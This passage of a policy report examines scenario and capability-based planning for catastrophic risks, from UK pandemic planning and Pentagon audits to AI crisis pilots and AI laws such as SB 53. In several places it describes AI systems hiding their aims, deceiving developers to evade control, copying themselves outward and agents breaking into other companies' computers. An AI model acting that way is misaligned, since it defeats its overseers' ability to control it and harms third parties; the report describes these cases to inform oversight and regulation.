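In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government to write a range of scenarios for each risk and set priorities more by impact and preparedness than by likelihood. The 2022 assessment replaced the flu scenario with more general ones for pandemics and new diseases. Hallett welcomed this, but called the improvements a work in progress and wanted the government to explain more clearly how it would follow the Academy's advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* gives the resulting recommendation that the UK's governments move away from "single reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assess a wider range.

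The public register changed less. Its 2023 edition no longer specified flu, but it still described only one pandemic scenario, in which an unnamed respiratory disease kills up to 840,000 people and nobody takes measures against it. Local planners who see only the public version can still prepare for too narrow a set of problems.

### RAND's assessment of six catastrophes

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the government to assess threats to human civilisation. RAND researchers carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards.

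| Hazard | Likelihood as reported |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Warming above 4°C | Under 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure |
| AI | Deeply uncertain |

The researchers asked the same questions about each of the six hazards rather than ranking them by probability: how it would unfold, what harm it would do, how good the evidence is and what anyone could do about it. They argued that the evidence for several was too thin to rank, and that comparing an estimate based on rock layers with one based on expert opinion would mislead more than inform. They then charted the hazards by quality of evidence and geographic reach. They recommend ordinary emergency plans for hazards with good evidence, such as small asteroids, and testing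 strategies against many scenarios, along with games and exercises, for those with poor evidence, such as AI. An oversight body can use this approach to decide how to handle each risk without knowing which is most likely.

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and infrastructure failures. They report surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 2% to 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, but don't adopt a figure of their own. They find "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humans within 30 years.

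That finding is not grounds for reassurance. The researchers warn that low confidence is different from low probability, and AI has advanced quickly since they wrote in 2024. According to the Government Office for Science, leading systems could complete software tasks of roughly 4 minutes about half the time in March 2024, and tasks of 12 hours at the same rate in February 2026.

The assessment's weakest part is its treatment of recovery. For each of the other five hazards, it lists ways to respond after the event. For AI, it marks recovery "not applicable" because the paths to catastrophe are too uncertain. Yet its closing chapter recommends scenarios for this kind of uncertainty. A planner could describe an AI-assisted attack on the power grid in enough detail to ask who would restart it and how, without knowing whether that attack or a different one was coming.

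### The UK's five AI futures

The Government Office for Science comes closer to this with its 2026 scenarios, which it developed with the AI Security Institute and the UK's technology department. By then it had six critical uncertainties because it had separated job losses from AI adoption.

| Scenario for 2030 | AI's abilities | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of mental tasks | Little economic benefit and a market correction |
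| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Free downloadable models help criminals |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most mental tasks | Countries can't easily check each other's compliance |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Mass job losses, with profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at nearly all mental tasks | Systems with hidden goals control critical services |

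The office assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios and assumes that the UK government introduces no new policies, so that officials can add their own and see what changes. In Take-Off, an arms race leads developers to neglect safety, the leading system conceals its aims, and attempted fixes appear to work. A regulator could use this scenario to test whether its incident reports would reveal anything if the system were hiding its behaviour.

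The health department adapted the scenarios by assuming that AI would be highly capable and keeping the three that fitted. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies to check them. Using only three scenarios saved effort, but it excluded the two in which AI falls short of expectations, and a health service that had bought expensive systems could suffer badly in either.

Take-Off, the scenario with the fastest AI progress, is also the only one built around AI that resists control. But the office acknowledges in its findings that AI could cause serious harm outside human control even without dramatic improvement. An official who relied on the five scenarios alone might assume that control becomes a concern only once AI is superhuman.

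The scenarios also go out of date. The office finished its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025, then replaced it 14 months later. A board that uses them for a release decision should check whether today's systems already exceed the abilities described in the scenarios with slower progress.

### Vivid stories, narrow sets and missing weights

Detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high (0.47% versus 0.14%), although an invasion was only one of many ways for relations to break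 down.

Philip Tetlock found a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After political experts worked through detailed scenarios, they raised their probabilities for so many outcomes that the totals came to well over 100%. So a board shouldn't ask people to estimate probabilities straight after a scenario workshop. It can give that job to a separate group, as Carpenter and colleagues propose. Vivid scenarios may still help draw directors' attention to a catastrophe. Willis and colleagues chose descriptions of events partly because people respond to those more readily than to odds.

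A set of scenarios also reflects the people who wrote it. UK health officials knew flu best and planned for flu, and Hallett found that groupthink often undermined the scientific advice to ministers. The expert vote that chose the first UK AI scenarios could similarly exclude a future that only one expert takes seriously. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues concede that analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies, and recommend that reviewers ask which plausible futures are missing. A board could also reserve one place in the set for a dissenter's scenario. In the release case, that might be the future imagined by the expert who put p at 5%.

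The hardest objection to answer is Schneider's, that scenarios without weights leave decision-makers unable to set priorities. Sometimes weights are unnecessary because one action, such as sharing warning signs in the release case, helps in every future or takes so little money or effort that nobody minds. When options conflict, as C and D do, somebody has to judge which futures deserve more attention. The board can do this openly by asking how likely the future without warning signs would have to be before it refused release. Otherwise, each director will probably apply private weights that the minutes won't show.

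### Do scenarios improve decisions?

The best-known success with scenarios is Shell's. In the early 1970s its planners described a future in which oil producers forced up prices, and the company is said to have coped better than its rivals when that happened in 1973. Most accounts of this come from people who worked on the scenarios, and companies whose scenarios did not include the next crisis have less reason to write about them.

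Experiments give modest support for scenario planning. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that students who used it were less easily swayed by how a problem was worded. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied transport specialists judging long-term investments. Using several scenarios did not consistently raise or lower the specialists' confidence, but it did move them towards investments they could adapt later. A board that feared being wrong about p would want that shift, but the researchers measured only the specialists' preferences, since the investments' results would take decades to appear.

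Evidence from governments is more limited. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used its first AI scenarios, but doesn't identify a policy that changed because of them. It could easily check for an effect by asking each department to record its preferred option before and after a workshop.

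## Scenarios and capability-based planning in defence

Defence planners have used scenarios longer than climate scientists or civil emergency planners have, and auditors have looked closely at how they use them. In the early twentieth century, US officers wrote colour-coded plans for possible wars, including Orange for Japan and Red for the United Kingdom. By the 1990s the Pentagon was sizing its forces mainly for one pair of wars, against Iraq and North Korea, according to Michael Fitzsimmons's 2019 study for the U.S. Army War College. Fitzsimmons quotes Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, as saying that since Vietnam the country had "never once gotten it right" when predicting its next war.

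### From one expected war to many

In a 2012 review for RAND of two decades of planning research, Paul Davis describes how planners moved away from preparing for a single expected war. They began by listing more possible wars, then realised that a label such as "war with North Korea" covers a huge number of different wars. Six things can vary: the two sides' aims and strategies, the warning time, the size of the forces, how well they fight, outside conditions such as the weather, and the assumptions in the planner's own model. With just three possibilities for each, one war has 3⁶ = 729 versions.

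A force that would win the standard version of a war scenario may lose many other versions. Davis writes that in the mid-to-late 1990s US forces could not have coped well with a war that began at short notice. If a fairly small force with precision weapons could have arrived quickly, they could have handled many more cases, though only in favourable circumstances, such as having helpful allies. A planner who looked only at the standard version would have seen little reason to pay for that force, because the US was already likely to win.

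This reasoning led to capability-based planning, which means deciding what an organisation must be able to do across many scenarios instead of preparing for the most likely one. The Pentagon adopted it in 2001. Its planners were to focus more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy would be or where the war would happen. Davis's definition also requires planners to work within a budget. In the early years, some planners refused to discuss particular adversaries at all, and they often put off choosing what to give up.

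### How capability-based planning works

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2007) lists the main elements of the method, which come down to these steps:

1. Set the goals that the organisation has to achieve.
2. List a wide range of threats, some specific and some generic.
3. Write scenarios that cover different periods and don't assume away known weaknesses, for instance by giving every overseas location good ports and roads.
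4. Work out what the organisation would have to be able to do in each scenario.
5. Compare that with what it can do now or already plans to do, and record both gaps and excesses.
6. Compare ways to fill the gaps, including giving up one capability to pay for another, and assess the risk of each trade.
7. Put the chosen mix into budgets and make somebody accountable for delivering it.

Planners need to record excess capabilities as well as shortfalls, because otherwise they can only add to the list. Davis warns that, without budget pressure, the exercise can turn into finding shortfalls and "seeking blank checks".

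Nobody can write detailed plans for 729 versions of every war, so Davis recommends a spanning set, a small group of test scenarios chosen so that a force that succeeds in all of them will probably succeed in whatever actually happens. In a study of long-range conventional strikes, RAND researchers found three kinds of test: one for speed, one for finding mobile targets, and one for destroying deeply buried facilities. A very fast missile might pass the speed test and fail the other two.

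The choice of scenarios can distort the planning that follows. In the 2000s the Department of Homeland Security derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats. The other three were a flu pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

Suppose planners rank capabilities by the share of the 15 scenarios in which they help. A capability that helps in all 12 terrorist attacks but in none of the other three disasters scores 80%, while one that helps only in those three scores 20%. If the planners gave the two groups equal weight, the capabilities would tie. The choice of scenarios therefore gave terrorism four times as much attention without anyone having to argue for it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the scenarios were still shaping the list of capabilities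 long after the threats had changed.

### The 2006 defence review

Congress required the Pentagon to review its strategy every four years and identify the forces best suited to carrying it out at "low-to-moderate" risk. For the 2006 review, a coordinating group was supposed to give the study teams ways to measure that risk. The group struggled to devise any and never issued its guidelines, so several teams relied mainly on professional judgement.

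One of those teams examined possible future threats and discussed what would happen to troops who encountered a genetically engineered pathogen without medical countermeasures. It decided that the Pentagon needed such countermeasures. GAO considered the reliance on judgement a weakness, because the Pentagon could not show how it had weighed one risk against another. That is a fair criticism of the review as a guide to spending. But unlike the managers in the Challenger case, the team recommended action on an unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic threat without a measure of its risk.

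The review's main study of military forces had a different problem, in that it revealed shortages without showing what would fix them. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officer, tested the planned forces against two overlapping wars and 23 smaller operations. It then repeated the test with demands like those of the war in Iraq. In that version, the forces could handle the Iraq-like demands, one conventional war and only 11 of the 23 smaller operations. The Joint Staff did not test a larger or different mix of forces.

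The review concluded that the forces were the right size. Within a year, the defence secretary announced plans for 92,000 more soldiers and marines. GAO found that nobody had overall responsibility for capability-based planning at the time of the review.

### Support for Strategic Analysis

The Pentagon already had a process meant to help, set up in 2002 and later called Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA). Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, was frustrated that he had no objective way to compare, say, a Navy request for ships with an Air Force request for fighters. Each service had its own scenarios and assumptions, which tended to favour the forces it already wanted.

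Under SSA, three offices prepared a common starting point for each threat. The policy office described the threat and the US objectives. The Joint Staff added a concept of operations, which set out how US forces would fight and the main units they would use. The Pentagon's cost and programme analysts, known as CAPE, then produced a "Detailed View" of the numbers and types of units needed. The services were to start from this package and explore different forces and ways of fighting.

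GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) concludes that SSA had not given senior leaders the support they needed. From August 2017 to February 2019, the auditors compared the Pentagon's guidance with the material it had produced since 2012, looked at examples of the services' analyses, and interviewed officials from the three offices and the four services.

The packages were cumbersome. A Detailed View for one threat took one to two years to build and approve, and CAPE stopped making new ones in 2012. The Joint Staff stopped producing concepts of operations through SSA in 2015. By September 2018, the library had no Detailed Views.

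The services' analyses also stayed close to the forces they already planned to buy. Officials told the auditors that the services were reluctant to carry out or share bolder analyses for fear of jeopardising their forces. All four services tended to assume their units would be highly ready for war, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more. But when leaders ordered a test of assumptions, the Air Force found that it could reduce risk by holding its purchases of F-35 fighters steady, instead of increasing them, and spending the savings on munitions.

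Finally, no organization compared options across the services. Officials mostly chose among them in the annual budget review, which left too little time for these decisions. Pentagon officials admitted in a 2016 memo that wars and large budget cuts, not SSA, had caused the big shifts in spending since the Cold War.

Much of this evidence comes from officials whose own offices had fought over the process they described. The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations but complained that parts of the report reflected particular offices' views. It also said the services routinely tested assumptions for their own use. GAO agreed that they did some of this but maintained that important assumptions remained untested. The public report omits details of those assumptions because they are classified.

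### Which failures belong to the method

The Pentagon asked GAO to say that SSA had been poorly implemented but was not fundamentally unsound. Davis (2016), in *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, a study Congress had requested, found faults in the design as well. The policy office's scenarios described many uncertainties and dilemmas, but each concept of operations then covered only one narrow set of possibilities. To explore others, staff needed a new concept and new data, so they rarely did. As a result, the process obscured the uncertainty it was meant to explore. By contrast, RAND's weapons study, described earlier, could run thousands of campaigns.

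Most of the detail was there to feed simulations of whole military campaigns. *Joint Force Operating Scenarios* (Spaeder, Adams and colleagues, 2021) defends it because a combat simulation needs exact locations and weapon performance. Such simulations do need that detail, but capability-based planning doesn't depend on having one, and Davis recommends simpler models, war games and spanning sets for strategic choices. The excessive detail was therefore a fault in SSA's design and not in the general method. Critics also told Davis that campaign analysis distracted from urgent problems such as securing nuclear weapons in a chaotic situation, which is the kind of unlikely catastrophe that many-scenario planning is supposed to bring to planners' attention.

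A service can't use simple models to work out exactly which units or weapons it needs. Fitzsimmons, who worked on Pentagon scenarios and interviewed more than a dozen other officials, thinks SSA was most useful for developing particular capabilities and programmes. He thinks it was less useful for setting strategy or the overall shape of the forces, because detailed data and formal procedures don't suit the way senior officials argue or bargain. He recommends separating the two jobs. A company could do the same by giving its board a short comparison of options and leaving the detailed model to the engineers who design the safeguards.

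The assumptions went untested mainly for institutional reasons. According to Spaeder and colleagues, the services did not trust how others would use the results in that year's budget. An officer who shows that the country could win with fewer ships gives every rival an argument for cutting ships, and better scenarios would not change that. Former civilian analysts told Inside Defense, for its article *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, that tension between their offices and the Joint Staff was healthy but often contributed to gridlock. The method requires somebody to compare options across the whole organisation, but it can't give anyone the authority to do so.

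Even with better management, capability-based planning has no built-in way to decide how much capability is enough. If no affordable force passes every test scenario, leaders have to choose which ones to fail, and Schneider's objection to scenarios without likelihoods applies again. Davis's 2012 review suggests showing leaders how each option performs in each scenario, then comparing overall value against cost under different strategic beliefs. In one illustration, the most expensive option is worth buying under one set of beliefs but wasteful under another. Leaders can then see what they disagree about, but they still have to resolve the disagreement.

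### What has happened since the audit

SSA produced its last plan in 2017, but the Pentagon never approved it for use. The three offices eventually agreed to end the process. In 2019 the services and Special Operations Command wrote their own joint scenario in six months, and the Marine Corps used it in five war games. Spaeder and colleagues, most of whom worked on Marine Corps planning, say staff could also adapt it when the Marine Corps changed its forces that summer. They wanted the Pentagon to make the arrangement permanent.

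Their account suggests that a detailed scenario doesn't have to take years to develop. But the services could vote on the new scenarios and the three central offices could not, so the organisations with the most to lose from an awkward scenario had the most control over it.

In April 2021 the Pentagon created an Analysis Working Group, which can independently assess any analysis that supports a decision by its top leaders. A February 2022 memo told staff to present several options, highlight key assumptions and test how results change if new technology performs better or worse than expected. GAO has since marked all three of its recommendations as implemented, but it notes that the memo does not explicitly require anyone to keep the common scenarios up to date, and that doing so will need sustained attention. The new rules address the faults GAO found, but they don't show that the services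 now test bolder options or buy different forces.

### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues applied capability-based planning to AI, asking what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. They chose four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

To avoid a lopsided set like the homeland-security one, the team described each kind of threat along three yes-or-no dimensions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For loss of control, they asked whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. That makes eight combinations per threat, or 32 across the four threats. The paper lists the final number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted one combination,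 the team preferred the more severe ones, so the set leans towards disasters.

They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already deployed. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
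- Would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?

They also rated the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales. They wrote down their reasons before giving scores, and imagined each capability being used as soon as a well-meaning government would know to use it. They then used five decision rules to turn the ratings into rankings. Under each rule, a capability's score was the share of scenarios in which it met that rule's condition.

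| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing condition in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

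Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action close to the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this holds up, a government could start preparing before it agrees on how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions scored just 4% and containing a deployed AI system came top with 32%. That rule favours containment, which is decisive in a smaller number of crises, over coordination, which helps a little in many.

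The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the rules use the same ratings and four of the five allow a capability that helps only partly. Only the fifth rule, which has a stricter test of effectiveness, changed the order. A government that cares most about stopping a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that rule.

The more useful result for an oversight body may be that most of the response needs advance preparation. The raters judged that a government could usually improvise only one of the 13 capabilities they assessed. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they considered 12 of the 13 indispensable, so a government that had built 11 of them could still fail. They thought existing institutions would cope better with biological and cyber attacks.

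These are the judgements of a small research team. It rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, and no more than two people rated each one. The full exercise would pair all 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, making 1,820 pairings, and the pilot covered at most a fifth of them. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so a real government's abilities would need a separate audit. Mengesha and colleagues treat their ranking as tentative and present the pilot as a demonstration of the method.

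### What option D's halt would need

Option D in the release case depends on the company halting its service when precursors appear. A capability-based planner would list what has to be in place first.

| What the company must do | What it needs before release | Could staff improvise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the precursor | Monitoring, and people who know what to look for | No, because they can't recover records that nobody kept |
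| Tell someone who can act | A named decision-maker and a deputy, reachable at any hour | Perhaps, with delays |
| Decide to halt | Authority that the board has already granted | Perhaps, after an argument about lost revenue |
| Cut off access | A tested shutdown that includes partners' servers | Unlikely |
| Keep the service off | Alternatives for customers who depend on it, such as hospitals | Only in part |

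All five have to work. The RDM analysis found that option D still passes in 11 of the 12 futures if the halt prevents two in five of the catastrophes that the safeguards miss. If the five steps succeed or fail independently, and each works with probability q, the company needs

q⁵ ≥ 0.4, so q ≥ 83%

The original assumption that the halt prevents nine in ten requires each step to work about 98% of the time. A single bad step can also ruin the plan. If monitoring catches only 30% of precursors in time, the halt can't be 40% effective even if every other step works perfectly. This calculation is a little pessimistic if the steps tend to fail together, because the failures then affect fewer separate occasions.

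The company could learn much of this before release by running an unannounced drill with an invented precursor and timing each step. The Pentagon's experience suggests assigning the drill to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the release, because a product team, like the armed services, has a reason to avoid a test that might end its programme.

In the scenario exercise, attackers could switch to a careless rival's model after a halt, and a drill would not help with that. A government would need the legal power to make the rival stop, and staff who could check that it had. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive preparations: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI developers and allied regulators already exist. The board could ask the regulator which institution would lead before it counts on option D.

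## What triggers review under AI laws and company safety frameworks

Option D works only if somebody looks for warning signs, and until recently AI companies could mostly decide for themselves whether to look. California now requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, the EU has a voluntary code, and Congress is considering stronger rules. These measures mostly base review on the size of the possible harm or the model's abilities, and none makes it depend on an expected loss in dollars. Their triggers can also miss some risks.

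### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also do one of these things:

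- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists this conduct as an alternative to the deaths and damage, but the statute requires both the conduct and the harm.

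California's $1 billion threshold applies to the size of the harm, without multiplying by its probability. The catastrophe in the release case would cost a hundred times that sum, so a low expected loss doesn't exempt it. The $1 billion outage doesn't count because an ordinary breakdown isn't on the list of conduct. Of these two risks, California's rule therefore picks out the release, while the company's $200 million threshold picks out the outage.

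A developer could still argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance is not "material", since the definition gives no minimum probability. But "material" covers unlikely catastrophes much better than "probable" would. According to FPF, New York's RAISE Act, while still a bill, covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. On an ordinary reading, that would exclude nearly all unlikely catastrophes.

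SB 53's figure of 50 people was a drafting choice. An earlier version set it at 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and would have required audits from 2030. The enacted version only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do if so. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

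Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after a loss of control. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report this precursor even if nobody is hurt. But a developer might not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, as several did in 2026, if the agent injured nobody and did not deceive the developer.

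SB 53 gives the state information but no power to stop a release. The state can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, a thousandth of what the company in the release case would gain from releasing now. The law also leaves out any model trained with less computing power than its threshold, however capable the model is, although a state department must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027. The single-incident rule could also exclude some large harms. If a model helped criminals steal $2 million from each of 1,000 firms, the damage would total $2 billion, but a court might count the thefts as 1,000 separate incidents.

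### Estimating risk under the EU code

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers who sign the EU's code agree to adopt a framework that keeps these risks "acceptable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They also agree to trace how each risk could lead to harm and to estimate its likelihood and severity. They can report the estimate as a rating such as "critical", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a probability distribution, so a money value is optional.

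The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), commits developers to methods that are often at least "the state of the art". They can use a simpler method only if it conclusively rules out the risk, which puts the burden of proof on them. But Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the state of the art and that researchers don't agree on it. A developer who submits a one-word rating and one who submits a full simulation could both claim to comply.

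Signatories must also have independent evaluators assess their models. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption saves work on minor updates, but if evaluators overlooked a danger in the older model, nobody has to look for it in the new one.

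Developers can decline to sign the Code of Practice and show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Unlike California, the EU can therefore act against a model as well as a false statement about it.

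### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

The largest developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes three. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI labels dangerous abilities High or Critical, and Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels. All three commit to withholding or halting a model if it reaches a level before the required safeguards are ready.

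Companies set different thresholds in their safety frameworks. In the early 2025 versions, Anthropic's main weapons threshold was met if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Google DeepMind asked whether a model could significantly help an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. OpenAI rated abilities High if they could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if they could open new ones.

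OpenAI also put a dollar figure in its definition of severe harm, which was death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 60 people and caused $100 billion in damage would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but not OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

A capability threshold needs no value for p or L, so it suits a risk with no track record. Staff in the release case could not say whether p was nearer 0.00625% or 1.6%, but they could test whether the model helps novices with a difficult step in making a weapon. As Touzet and colleagues objected, such a test measures a source of risk, not the risk itself. That is a weakness if the board wants to set a budget, but much less of one if it only needs to know when to begin a review.

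The bigger problem is that the company chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and can change both. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without those safeguards. This makes some sense for one company, since holding back achieves less once a careless rival has released a similar model. But if every company did this, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

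Mengesha also criticises the frameworks for treating each hazard separately. A cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, for instance, or a model might copy itself to outside computers but fail to improve itself further. Neither case fits neatly into one company's list of levels, so it isn't clear who would have to do what. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies file their plans for a shared set of scenarios in advance, so that each would at least know how the others intended to respond.

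### Who has to prove what

A good trigger only starts a review, and the evidence may be inconclusive. At the teleconference before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. Legislators can put the burden of proof on the developer or on the government, and that choice can decide the outcome when a risk has no historical record.

In the release case, safeguards are worth buying if p is above 0.25%, and refusing release is best if p is above 4%. If the company has to show that p is below 0.25% before it can release the model without safeguards, it must add them, because its own range reaches 1.6%. If the government instead has to show that p is above 4% before it can intervene, it can't, and the company can release immediately on the same evidence.

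What the government can order matters as well. Suppose p is either 0.00625% or 1.6% and nobody knows which.

| Compared with releasing now | If p is 0.00625% | If p is 1.6% | Worth doing if the chance of the higher p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require safeguards | Loses $195 million | Gains $1,080 million | 15% |
| Refuse release | Loses $994 million | Gains $600 million | 62% |

A regulator who can require safeguards should act on much weaker evidence than one who can only block the model. If the law allows only a ban, officials have good reason to hesitate and judges to demand strong proof.

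### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, takes a different approach.

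| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A government block, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Failure to get approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet government standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary |
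| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court order |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act puts the burden most clearly on the developer, who could not release an advanced model without approval. Before introducing it, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. But an approval rule also delays harmless models, and the public goes without their benefits in the meantime.

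The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act give similar reasons in a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, argues that "no industry gets to police itself". Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, thinks companies should be able to show that they have done the necessary work before their systems are widely used.

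Under this proposal, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so they would have to count some of the harm that their own risk registers leave out, though no developer could pay more than it is worth. Hashim and colleagues think the main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

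The FRONTIER Act began as a more limited bill. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's first sponsors wanted one set of national rules instead of differing state laws, and oversight only for the biggest developers and most advanced models. Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, wanted regulation to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation". Lori Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

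In a joint letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other advocacy groups urged Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. They argued that voluntary disclosure lets companies choose what to reveal, and that the companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

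### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators.

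There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. Officials with the power to block models could use it against companies they dislike. Hashim, though a critic of the draft, describes Anthropic as a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". A mistaken order would also harm the developer and its users, and a judge who hears both sides might prevent that.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators who certify themselves to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, and the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. Hashim still credits the draft with useful provisions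 on security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The word "imminent" is probably the biggest obstacle for a risk that nobody can quantify. A judge could apply it to a model that is attacking hospitals today. Before a release, however, the catastrophe still depends on who gets the model, what they try and whether anyone stops them, so the government would struggle to show that it is imminent. By the time it is, people may already have downloaded copies that nobody can recall.

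### What 24 experts thought of legal measures

Experts in a RAND study were doubtful about strict rules. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the study, an online Delphi panel of 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the panel judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were.

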